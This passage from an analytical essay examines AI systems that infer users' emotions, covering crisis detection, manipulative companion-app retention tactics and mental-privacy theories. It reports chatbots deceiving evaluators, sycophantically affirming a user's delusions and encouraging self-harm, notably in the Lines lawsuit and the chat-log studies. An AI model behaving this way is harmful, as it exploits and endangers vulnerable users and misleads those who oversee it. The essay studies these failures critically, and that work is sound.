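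Simulated users can't show how many real people would reward harmful encouragement, or whether real conversations contain clues that identify those people. A language model playing a gullible patient also rates replies far more consistently than a person would. A real gambler might approve of encouragement at night and rate it badly the next morning. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, such as a booking system that always failed. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm under conditions that favour it, but doesn't estimate how often that happens in products.

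There is some evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human evaluators' approval learned to mislead them about factual and programming questions. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which used thumbs-up ratings in training, also suggests that approval can reward the wrong behaviour outside a simulation. Both cases support the general claim about approval, but neither shows a model singling out a vulnerable minority. Studies with paid evaluators would be unlikely to show this, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer.

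### The commercial motive

A company can reward exploitation by training a system on users' approval, or by keeping whichever version of a product holds people's attention longest or sells most. The usual reply is that manipulation is bad for business because customers who notice it will leave.

De Freitas and colleagues tested this by showing 1,137 people one of the companion's farewell replies and asking them to imagine that they used the app. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using it averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm, 70 after it said that it needed them, and 43 after the hook about one more thing. People rated that hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they were no more inclined to leave or complain. These were reactions to a single imagined exchange, and someone who met the same hook every night might tire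 of it. Still, they suggest that users would object to being grabbed or told they were needed, but would tolerate the hook, which had kept people longest.

Companies used similar methods before chatbots could hold a conversation. Susser and colleagues describe messages that the ride-hailing company Uber sent to drivers who tried to stop work, such as one telling drivers they were $10 away from earning $330. The target was arbitrary. The message relied on a common preoccupation with reaching goals, and the only personal information it required was the driver's earnings that day.

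A case involving Facebook comes closer to exploiting an emotional state. In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked internal document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen at vulnerable moments. According to the report, Facebook could tell from posts, pictures and other activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves on the site, not to target advertisements.

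According to Susser and colleagues, the company did not deny that someone could use such insights to influence vulnerable teenagers. If Facebook's reply was accurate, the case is evidence that the capability existed, but not that anyone used it. But it also means that the teenagers' protection depended on company policy, which a company can change and outsiders find hard to check. It is also uncertain how accurate the analysis was, since a teenager can post about being useless as a joke. An advertiser might not mind such errors, because a campaign that costs little and sells more to insecure people can be profitable even when it reaches many people who feel fine.

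Conversations with a chatbot could give advertisers much more useful personal information than online posts do. People post for an audience, but they may tell a chatbot that they can't sleep after a break-up, and it can ask follow-up questions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, describes an experiment in which models drew personal information out of users and then worked sponsored content into their replies. With GPT-4o, 13% more participants said the model had influenced them when it showed advertising than when it didn't. Because the comparison was with no advertising, the result doesn't show how much the personal information contributed.

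An advertisement in a chat can use an interest that the user disclosed, as when someone asks which walking boots are waterproof and sees an advertisement for boots. The system can also infer when a user is vulnerable and time an offer to that moment, for example by waiting until someone who can't sleep after a break-up sounds desperate before offering a subscription. A promise never to share conversations with advertisers would not prevent the second practice, because the company that runs the chatbot can choose the moment itself without sharing the conversation.

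## Whether a system has a duty to notice distress

A company whose chatbot can tell when a sleepless user sounds desperate could use that moment to sell a subscription or to get the person help. The chance to help is the best argument for letting systems make deeper inferences. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will talk with some who are close to suicide or losing touch with reality, and some of them will show it in what they write. If the system can recognise the signs and has a response that helps, and the company can provide it without sacrificing much, then the company ought to make the system respond. The reason is the same as in the philosopher Peter Singer's example, where a passer-by ought to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond.

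The company can't avoid this by making no inferences, because the chatbot will still reply. Suppose a man writes that he has given away his dog and said goodbye to his sister, then asks how much of his medicine would be dangerous. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request can look ordinary by itself but mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. A plain factual answer may be the worst reply the chatbot could give this man.

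Sometimes a user reveals their distress only to an AI system. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide. She had told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

The pond example leaves out much of what makes the problem hard. The passer-by can see that the child is drowning, but a chatbot has to watch all its users to find the few in danger, and because most users are fine, it will raise false alarms. Some adults in distress don't want a company to intervene, and others may hide their distress once they know a system is looking for it.

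### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, gave estimates of how common three kinds of sign were.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

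To make the estimates, the company wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, had outside mental health experts review them, and measured how often such conversations occurred in real use. It called the results an initial analysis that might change materially. The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

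ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the 2025 shares still held, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania. The shares may well have changed, but NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on the 2025 data in September when it estimated that more than a million weekly users discuss suicide and self-harm.

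The estimates count signs in text, so they miss people who hide their distress and may include people who are not in danger. With signs this rare, even a very low rate of false alarms can distort the total. If a detector's errors are known, a standard formula corrects for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector finds 90% of real cases (its sensitivity, or recall) and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users (its false-positive rate). If it flags 0.15% of all users, the true share of users with the sign is about 0.056%, little more than a third of the flagged share. OpenAI did not publish these error rates, but it warned that small differences in measurement could greatly change the numbers. Its estimates are good evidence that many people bring a crisis to ChatGPT, but they are a poor guide to the exact number.

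### When seven alarms in eight are false

The same arithmetic limits what a system can do with an alarm. As an illustration, take a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, and suppose that 0.15% of users are in crisis. Out of a million users:

- people in crisis: 1,500, of whom the detector flags 1,350 and misses 150
- other people: 998,500, of whom it flags 9,985 by mistake
- share of alarms that are right: 1,350 / 11,335 ≈ 12%

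Finding every person in crisis would raise the share of correct alarms to only 13%. For half the alarms to be correct, the designers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.14%.

Some detectors may already do better than this example. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many from a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model flagged 81 of the participants' messages as expressing suicidal thoughts. Two researchers read all 81 and agreed with the model about 69. The model was less reliable at detecting thoughts of violence, where the researchers confirmed 82 of the 133 messages it flagged.

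Users wrote about 217,000 of the messages, so the 12 mistaken suicide flags amount to one in every 18,000 user messages. At that rate, someone who sends 50 messages a week has about a 0.3% chance of a false alarm each week. If the detector still found 90% of people in crisis, about a third of its alarms would be right. But nobody measured what share of them it found. The researchers had set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and did not read all the messages the model left unflagged, so it could have missed many cases.

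Whether 12% is good enough depends on the response. Let p be the chance that an alarm is right, B the good that the response does for someone in crisis, and C the harm that it does to someone who isn't. The response is worthwhile if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

At 12%, B must be more than about 7.4 times C. The judgments in the last column are based on rough guesses about B and C, and people could reasonably disagree about the middle rows.

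| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Acceptable at 12%? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask gently how the person is | A moment's irritation | Yes |
| Show a helpline number | Small, unless it appears so often that people stop reading it | Yes |
| Switch to a more cautious model | Perhaps worse help with an ordinary request | Usually |
| Alert a friend the user has chosen | A frightened friend and an embarrassed user | Only after a further check |
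| Call the police | Officers at the door, and a reason never to confide again | No |

A gentle question also works as a second test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of people in crisis say yes when the chatbot asks whether they are thinking of harming themselves, and 2% of the others do. Of the 11,335 people with alarms, 810 of those in crisis and about 200 of the rest would say yes. About 80% of the people who said yes would therefore be in crisis, which would make a stronger response easier to justify.

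However, 540 people in crisis would have said no. A system that took "no" as final would leave them without help, so it should stay careful in what it says next and leave the offer of help open.

The 12% is an average over all alarms, and some messages are much stronger evidence than others. If someone writes that they have just taken an overdose, the chance that they are in danger is far higher, and calling emergency services may be the only response that could work in time.

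### What ChatGPT does after an alarm

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of what a deployed system does. Since 2025, ChatGPT has shown helpline numbers, suggested breaks during long sessions and moved sensitive conversations from some models to others that OpenAI considers safer. OpenAI also trains it to refuse requests for suicide methods. None of these steps involves notifying anyone else about the user.

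OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced an optional feature that lets an adult name one person for the company to alert. That person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring then detects a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them directly. Trained reviewers look at the case, ideally within an hour, and decide whether to send an alert.

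According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the alert to a user's trusted contact gives only the general reason and includes none of the conversation. It also warns that the system may have misread the situation. The user always finds out before a person reviews the case.

This design is sensible for a detector that is often wrong, because a person checks each alert before it reaches a friend. But human review limits how many alerts the system can raise. If 1% of ChatGPT's users enrolled, the detector in the illustration would send reviewers about 100,000 cases a week. OpenAI describes a small team, so its real threshold is presumably much stricter, and a stricter threshold misses more people. The feature also protects only those who set it up beforehand, which NPR warns may be hard for someone already in crisis.

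For teenagers, the alert goes to a parent or guardian who has linked their account to the child's. The evidence so far is discouraging. In October, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had tested the chatbot extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. Three days later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described a report that alerts had not reached parents. An alert can fail because the system missed the danger or because it detected the danger but sent nothing, and the company would have to fix these failures differently.

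An alert to parents also can't help a teenager with no linked account. To apply protections more widely, a company can estimate users' ages from their behaviour, as OpenAI began doing in January 2026. But the system then has to infer a user's age as well as their current state of mind, and a mistake about either can lead to the wrong response. A mistake about age either restricts an adult's freedom or leaves a teenager without the protections.

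Moore and colleagues note that Anthropic has also added restrictions to Claude to address mental health problems, and that Character.AI announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18. Character.AI's rule requires knowing a user's age but not their mood. It avoids false alarms about distress by treating all children alike, which is reasonable if such role-play is risky for most of them.

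### Recognising distress and still replying badly

AI systems may be worse at responding to distress than at detecting it, although the argument for a duty to notice assumes that detection is the difficult part. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to sources of help.

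The chat logs collected by Moore and colleagues show the same gap in real conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. After the 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66% of cases, but it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56%. In 10% of cases it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. After messages about violence, it discouraged the user in 17% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 33% and 17%, without reconciling them.

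These percentages describe 19 people whose conversations had gone badly enough for them or their families to come forward, so they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots fail people in general. But the cases do show that a chatbot can respond to someone's pain with sympathetic words and then make things worse.

A follow-up, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), tested whether newer models do better by having other models write the next reply in 589 stretches of conversation from 18 such users. GPT-5.4 almost never facilitated harm, and it discouraged self-harm or violence in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% for the original chatbots and 5% for a small Qwen model.

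Some of the newer models' improvement over the original chatbots may come from how the researchers selected the conversations, because they chose ones that contained harmful behaviour. When they reran GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original replies, it showed behaviour linked to delusions in 50% of its new replies, compared with 86% of the originals.

Adding 350 earlier messages to a conversation raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%. This may not contradict OpenAI's October 2025 report that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, because the long-conversation results it published came from cases in which someone asks for instructions for self-harm. A model can refuse those requests without trying to talk the person out of self-harm. GPT-5.4's results fit this explanation, since it rarely helped with harm but often failed to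 speak against it.

OpenAI has since trained ChatGPT to track risk as it builds up. The company reports that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but it doesn't give the starting rate. The share of replies that are still unsafe could be 40%, for example, if the safe rate rose from 40% to 60%, or 10% if it rose from 60% to 90%.

Experts also disagree about what a good reply is. In OpenAI's 2025 evaluations, clinicians rating the same replies as desirable or undesirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If they had rated half the replies undesirable, chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be only about 0.4 to 0.5. A company can train its chatbot to avoid plainly dangerous replies, but for many other cases there is no agreed standard to train it on.

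### The lawsuit brought by Michael Lines

Michael Lines, who filed a lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 July 2026, says he told ChatGPT what was wrong. Lines is a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder who attempted suicide in March 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a page from one of the two firms representing him, lists seven claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, including product liability and negligence. The details that follow are his allegations, which no court has yet tested.

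According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Lines had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis. On 1 March 2025 he wrote that he believed he was "the son of man" but could not really bring himself to believe it. Later in the conversation, he said he was "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion". GPT-4o allegedly replied that he was describing a powerful spiritual awakening, possibly a divine calling, and that doubt was "part of the journey".

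He allegedly raised the same doubt at least twice more. On 22 March he wrote that the conversation was false and manipulation by GPT. The next day he again wondered whether his thoughts were real, and the chatbot, writing as Jesus, assured him he was not delusional. On the day of the overdose he asked the chatbot for help. He later wrote that he had taken enough, and it allegedly replied that he was in control of the next step. An emergency team found him unconscious several hours later, after a wellness check, and he spent almost two weeks in hospital.

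A complaint quotes only what one side selected from weeks of conversation. In February 2026, before Lines sued, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment on the mental health cases against it, because first filings often leave out relevant facts. Even if every quotation is accurate, a court would have to decide whether the replies caused the attempt. Lines had already had a manic episode on a plane in February, so he might have become seriously ill without a chatbot.

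If the quotations are accurate, though, Lines had disclosed his diagnosis and said plainly that he feared he was deluded, so noticing his distress didn't require a sophisticated detector. His case supports a duty to respond to what people say about themselves much more than a duty to infer what they leave unsaid. The attempt came about a month before OpenAI released the sycophantic update it later withdrew, so that update can't explain the replies.

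The alleged exchange also shows how badly a system can go wrong when it tries to remove a user's doubt. The physics tutor helped unsure students by explaining why their correct answers were correct. But Lines was unsure of a false belief, and his doubt may have been his best remaining protection. A good reply would have taken the doubt seriously, mentioned his diagnosis and urged him to call his doctor that day.

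Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes the similar case of Jacob Irwin, who came to believe he had made a breakthrough in physics. When he told ChatGPT that he suspected he was unwell, it assured him that he was mentally sound. Within months he had been hospitalized three times and diagnosed with a severe manic episode. In both cases the user reportedly suggested the correct explanation and the chatbot argued against it, though two cases can't show how often this happens.

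### Surveillance, paternalism and silence

Lines also alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature built a psychiatric profile of him and used it to keep him talking. His lawyers argue that a company that stores and assesses so much of what its users write should have noticed that he was in danger. The complaint objects to how much information the system had about him and also to how little it did with that information. These objections are compatible because the first is about what the profile was allegedly used for, but a system that tracked users more closely to notice danger would make that first objection more serious.

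OpenAI's *safety summaries* show the difficulty. Since May 2026, a specially trained model has written short notes about earlier signs of danger so that ChatGPT can consider them in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, not for general personalisation. In OpenAI's own tests, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a false note about someone's suicidal thoughts could affect how the system treats them the following week, when they ask about something else.

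The objection to surveillance is weak when a chatbot only responds to a user's message, since it has to process the message to reply at all. The objection is stronger when the company keeps a note, and stronger still when an employee reads the conversation or someone else receives an alert. Each of these steps may be worthwhile, but the company needs better evidence of danger for more intrusive steps, and users should know in advance that any of them can happen.

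A duty to notice distress could also lead to paternalism, since an adult may want to talk about dark thoughts without anyone intervening. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that talking about suicidal thoughts can benefit patients, so a chatbot that ended every such conversation with a phone number might do harm. But someone in the middle of a manic episode may be unable to judge what they need. The best answer is to let people decide while they are well, as Trusted Contact does. However, Trusted Contact covers only suicide. Even if it had existed and Lines had enrolled, the message about a delusion that he allegedly sent on 1 March would not have met its conditions.

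Some people will also say less about their distress if they know a system may alert someone. In the illustration, the detector misses 150 of the 1,500 people in crisis. If fear of an alert stopped a fifth of the 1,500 from writing about their distress, the system would miss those 300 people, twice as many as it misses by mistake, and could not offer them a helpline or a kind reply. Nobody has measured how many people would react this way. An alert might have saved Rottenberg's life, but she might have told the chatbot nothing if she had expected it to tell her parents.

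This is a reason to limit alerts sent to other people and to explain exactly what triggers them, not to keep the system secret. Secrecy would work only until the first unexpected alert became news. After that, people would have good reason to distrust every assurance about what the chatbot does with their words.

### Saying only what the evidence supports

A system can also reduce the harm of false alarms by claiming less. In their workshop paper *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*, Lee and Calvo (2026) discuss health chatbots that read signals such as heart rate from wearable devices. They warn that people tend to take sensor data as objective, so when a chatbot says "you are stressed", its guess can sound like a measurement. The alert may also make users anxious, raising their heart rate and setting off another alert.

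They propose instead that the chatbot report "heightened arousal", meaning that the body is more active than usual, and then ask the user whether the cause is exercise, a meeting, excitement, anxiety or something else. They also want users to be able to correct the system's mistakes and to pass a serious alert on to a professional.

With this wording, the system reports a bodily signal instead of an emotion and leaves the person to interpret it. This fits the evidence on emotion recognition, since a racing heart can accompany many feelings or result from climbing the stairs. But "heightened arousal detected" sounds clinical and could alarm people too. The system could make the same claim in ordinary language by saying, "Your heart rate is higher than usual. Have you been exercising?"

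Lee and Calvo did not test the proposal, and part of it is circular. They want the chatbot to switch to gentler wording when it detects that someone may be anxious, but the wording is gentler because such detections are unreliable. It would be simpler to use the gentler wording with everyone and, as they suggest elsewhere in the paper, reserve uninvited alerts for higher-risk situations.

A chatbot should word its response tentatively when the evidence of distress is weak and more directly when it is strong. If a user's pulse is high, it should ask about exercise. If a user writes that life feels pointless, it should ask directly and kindly about suicide and give a helpline number. If a user says they have taken an overdose, it should immediately tell them to call an ambulance, give them the number and urge them to get help from anyone nearby.

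## Mental privacy and what robots should know

A machine could infer how someone feels and do nothing about it. Suppose the woman with the two pill bottles lost her sister in the spring and has told nobody how badly she is coping. Her robot notices that she speaks more slowly, leaves the curtains closed and still puts out a second cup, and it infers that she is grieving. It tells nobody, treats her as before and deletes the inference at midnight. If she found out a year later, she might feel that the robot had taken something from her, even though nothing bad had come of it.

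### Four accounts of privacy

One familiar account treats privacy as control over information. Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger’s Robot*, quotes Alan Westin's 1967 definition of privacy as a claim to decide when, how and to what extent other people learn about you. By that standard the robot wronged her. She never decided to let it know about her grief, and deleting the inference did not give her that decision back. But a neighbour who sees the closed curtains and guesses the reason also learns something the woman did not choose to reveal, and few people would blame the neighbour. If privacy meant control over every conclusion others draw, it would require control over their minds.

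Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* deals better with the neighbour. On this theory, information about a person should move in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to chatbots and lists some relevant factors: the type of information, the social context, who receives it and on what terms. Neighbours expect to notice one another's curtains, and patients expect a nurse to notice low spirits. A care robot that infers grief and tells nobody may therefore do nothing wrong, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner that did the same would be going beyond its job.

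The theory is less useful where norms don't exist yet. Few people have lived with a robot that notices moods, so the first companies to sell one could set the norm by doing so. The theory also fits best when one party passes information to another, but this woman told the robot nothing, and it drew its conclusion from a cup and some curtains.

In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed mental privacy as a human right, together with cognitive liberty, mental integrity and psychological continuity. In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) describes such rights mainly as protection against attempts to read or manipulate the mind. On this account, a robot that infers a user's grief without permission infringes her right, whatever it does afterwards.

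The neighbour is a difficulty here too. Ienca and Andorno were writing about neurotechnology, such as devices that record brain activity, which people have no ordinary way to hide. Grief shows in the voice and posture, and people expect others to see some of it. The robot falls between these cases because it used only signals a visitor could have noticed, but it watched for weeks without a break, which no visitor does. A right that covered both brain scans and glances would be impossible to respect, so its defenders need to say how much observation it takes before noticing someone's feelings becomes reading their mind.

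In the doctoral thesis *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots*, Coggins (2024) argues that work on robots has mostly treated privacy as a question of who gets which information. People also need time away from others, when they can stop managing how they come across. A guest who stays too late intrudes on that time even without learning anything, and a machine can do the same if people respond to it as if it were a person. Coggins retells a journalist's story about students at MIT who shared a workspace with Kismet, a robot with an expressive face. When they worked late, they put up a curtain between themselves and the robot because its gaze distracted them.

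On this account, the woman lost no privacy to the silent robot unless she felt that it was watching her. If she felt watched and held back her tears at breakfast, she lost some privacy, and she would have lost just as much to a robot that inferred nothing. Someone in mourning may want to be alone so that nobody sees the state she is in. This weakens the objection that a guest who won't leave is a nuisance and not a threat to privacy, because for her the two are hard to separate.

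The accounts differ further if the details of the case change.

| Account of privacy | Robot silently infers grief, then deletes the record | It does the same with her permission | It infers nothing but follows her around, chatting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control over information | Wrong | Acceptable | No objection |
| Contextual integrity | Depends on the robot's role | Usually acceptable | No objection |
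| Right to mental privacy | Wrong | Acceptable | No objection |
| Relief from social presence | No loss if she is unaware of it | A loss if she feels watched | A loss |

Only the relief account explains what is wrong with the chatty robot, so privacy can't be about information alone. For judging the silent robot, a comparison with the neighbour is more useful than choosing one definition of privacy. She can see the neighbour's window, knows roughly what someone could notice from there and can close her own blinds. She can't protect herself from the robot like this if nobody has told her that it infers moods. The secrecy was most of the wrong done to her, and without further consequences that wrong was small. A robot would be much more like the neighbour if it announced on its first day that it tries to notice moods and had a switch to turn this off.

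### When no human sees the data

Some lawyers would say that the robot can't have reduced her privacy, because no person learned anything. Kerr quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote that computer searches do not invade privacy because the programs are not sentient. The legal scholar Matthew Tokson concluded that people lose no privacy, as the law understands it, when only automated systems handle their information. On that view, the robot could have kept its file on her for ever without reducing her privacy, as long as no person opened it.

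Kerr disagrees. He starts from the idea that a person has privacy about a fact, relative to a particular observer, if that observer does not know it. The philosopher Martijn Blaauw adds that privacy comes in degrees. It shrinks as more observers learn more facts, and an observer can reduce it even without full knowledge. Whether a machine can reduce a person's privacy therefore depends on whether it can know something about them, or come close enough to knowing it.

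Kerr bases his answer on *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A cat can know that it sees a bird even though it can't explain why its eyesight is reliable. By the same reasoning, a program that the retailer Target used to work out which customers were pregnant could form justified beliefs about them without being conscious. Critics reply that a thermometer is reliable but knows nothing, so some also require a knower to grasp what would support the belief. Kerr thinks that robots can meet a mild version of this requirement. His example is Xavier, a 1990s robot that estimated its position from uncertain sensor readings and kept revising the estimate as it moved.

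Kerr concludes that machines can reduce people's privacy with no human involved. But Xavier's beliefs were about corridors rather than private matters such as grief, and in 2019 Kerr thought that the voice assistant Alexa could not form beliefs. Language models that draw conclusions about people from conversation are a much better example of his point.

The best objection is that people don't mind being known in this thin way. They mind that somebody might pity them, gossip about them or think less of them, and a program can form a reliable belief without doing any of these. A spell-checker processes every word of a diary, and it would be odd to say that using one reduces the writer's privacy. Kerr explains what is at stake using machines that act on their beliefs, such as police robots that could use lethal force. A critic can agree that these machines are dangerous and say that the danger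 comes from the action.

The objection succeeds for the robot that deletes its inference at midnight. Kerr's argument shows at most that she had a little less privacy that day, and he says he is not trying to establish when such a loss wrongs anyone. But the objection fails for systems that act on what they infer. If an insurer's program inferred her grief from her voice and raised her premium, she could reasonably complain that it had used something private. Under Posner's rule, she would have no such complaint until a clerk opened the file. A software update could also turn a harmless system into one that acts on its inferences, and she would have no way to tell.

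Kerr's argument also has an awkward consequence for emotions. He bases privacy on what observers know, and he does not count a belief that is true only by luck as knowledge. Inferences about emotion are often unreliable, so a robot might guess a user's grief only by luck. On Kerr's account, that guess would leave her privacy intact, and so would wrongly recording her as depressed. She could fairly object to both. People may dislike machines that read feelings partly because the machines misjudge them, and his account does not cover that objection.

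Public opinion partly supports Posner's view. Mathur, Liang and colleagues asked 200 American adults what data they would let a home robot use and store (*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, 2026). Some questions described an autonomous robot, and others described a robot controlled remotely by a person who could see the data. The table shows the share of participants who would allow each kind of recording.

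| Robot and where it stores data | Speech, only while interacting | Speech, all the time | Video, only while interacting | Video, all the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous, at home | 76.5% | 23.0% | 63.0% | 19.0% |
| Autonomous, in the cloud | 68.5% | 9.0% | 46.0% | 6.0% |
| Remote operator, at home | 66.0% | 13.5% | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Remote operator, in the cloud | 61.0% | 6.5% | 42.0% | 4.5% |

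In every comparison, more people accepted the autonomous robot than one with a human viewer, so a human viewer does seem to reduce acceptance. But continuous listening put off far more people than a human viewer did. Only 23% would let even an autonomous robot listen all the time with the data stored at home. That figure should have been much higher if people thought listening by a machine alone was harmless. Some who refused may have feared that a person would obtain the recordings later, though, and the questions did not separate that fear from a dislike of the machine's listening.

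### Agreeing to share words

Her permission would make the robot's inference acceptable on most of these accounts, but it is hard to give permission for an inference. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish a chatbot's *memory*, the facts it extracts from what a user has typed, from *inference*, the conclusions it draws beyond them. In their example, Alice asks a chatbot to help her email her manager to ask for sick leave. She has chosen to share the email, but a language model can plausibly also infer something about her position at work, her relationship with her manager and her general health, none of which she has mentioned.

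Robin Staab and colleagues made this a central worry about language models in 2023 with *Beyond Memorization*. They gave models Reddit posts and asked them to infer personal attributes such as the writer's location, income and sex, which the models did with up to 85% accuracy. In one of their examples, a writer complains about being stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. The writer probably didn't think of the complaint as revealing where they live. Monteiro and colleagues cite later studies that extended the worry to images and to personality traits in chatbot conversations, and others on how such leaks build up over repeated conversations.

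Agreeing to each disclosure separately does not amount to agreeing to what they reveal together. Kerr imagines a shopper whose trolley contains cocoa-butter lotion, a large bag, mineral supplements and a bright blue rug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of shoppers are pregnant and that each of these four purchases is four times as common among them as among other shoppers. One purchase raises the chance that a shopper is pregnant from 2% to about 8%. If the purchases are otherwise unrelated, all four together raise it to 84%:

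odds of pregnancy = (0.02 / 0.98) × 4⁴ ≈ 5.2

A customer who would happily let the shop record any one of these purchases might be horrified by the total.

The shop can learn the multiplier of four only from earlier customers, so whether a blue rug reveals something private about a customer depends on what strangers have let the shop record. Consent also becomes outdated as models improve. Someone who shared a year of conversations with a weak model in 2023 did not knowingly agree to what a stronger model could infer from them now. Deleting a stored conclusion does little to protect privacy if the model can infer it again from the same conversations.

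Telling users to be careful is a weak remedy because, according to research that Monteiro and colleagues cite, users struggle to anticipate what a model can infer from their text. Removing names and addresses doesn't solve the problem either, since Alice's email would reveal almost as much without them.

It would make more sense for a system to ask permission to draw a particular type of conclusion for a particular purpose. A pupil can answer the question "May I try to tell when you're unsure, so that I can explain things better?" The usual request to use someone's data to improve their experience is much harder to judge, because it leaves open whether the system will look for doubt, grief or a gambling habit. Specific requests work best for shallow inferences, because it is hard for people to consent in advance to a search for weak points they may not know they have.

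### What people accept

People who see what a model can infer about them are often less upset than this argument might suggest. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew conclusions about people from their own ChatGPT histories and linked each conclusion to the messages behind it. In each of six categories, such as relationships and goals, eighteen regular users chose one conclusion that stood out, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. The users rated 215 conclusions in all. They rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average and judged 77% of the conclusions accurate. One participant said it was almost like a journal.

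Even so, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Some conclusions were wrong, as when the tool treated a detail from a job advertisement that someone had pasted in as a fact about that person. Others were accurate but exposed something sensitive, such as gender identity or unpublished research. Participants also thought that about one in seven accurate conclusions was not useful for the system to know.

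Participants were least comfortable with conclusions that were both intrusive and surprising, with an average comfort of 1.7. Intrusive but unsurprising ones averaged 3.2, though there were only 12 of them. One woman said, "Oh, my God, it knows," when she read that she might be socially isolated. She did not dispute the conclusion, but she hadn't expected the system to reach it from what she had typed. This supports the idea that secrecy is a large part of the problem, because people can prepare for an inference they know about. The participants were experienced users who had agreed to analyse their own conversations for a study, so others might well be less comfortable.

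Children react to unexplained knowledge too, even when the secret is trivial. In *The Robot Who Knew Too Much*, a pilot study at Disney Research, Leite and Lehman had 28 children aged 4 to 10 tell a story about two superheroes. Each child then secretly chose two new characters and shut them in a treasure chest while the experimenter looked away. A robot called Jimmy used hidden radio tags to detect which characters were missing from their original box. Hidden people controlled Jimmy's speech and movements as it chatted with the child and told a story. For half of the children, the story featured the superheroes they had already mentioned, and for the other half it featured the characters in the chest.

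Leite and Lehman report that all the children in the second group noticed. Those aged 7 to 10 reacted more openly than the younger ones, and girls reacted more negatively than boys. But afterwards the children liked the robot as much as the control group did and were just as willing to meet it again. With 14 children in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the comparisons by age and sex are even weaker. Still, it suggests that a company can't rely on satisfaction ratings to find out whether its product has unsettled someone.

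Adults also care about who receives an inference. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, average comfort was 3.8 when the chatbot company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.6 when advertisers used it, and 2.3 when outside services used it to act on the person's behalf. Contextual integrity predicts this pattern better than a right to mental privacy does, because only the inference's recipient and purpose change between cases.

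The type of mental state also matters, though not quite as one would expect from the depth of inference. In *Mind-Reading Machines* (2022), Grundke, Stein and Appel asked Americans to read about Ellix, a fictional robot with more than 100 sensors. One description gave Ellix the ability to detect thoughts, and another gave it the ability to detect emotions. In the first experiment, with 335 people, a third description mentioned the sensors but no ability to read minds. Participants rated how uneasy the robot made them, from 1 to 7.

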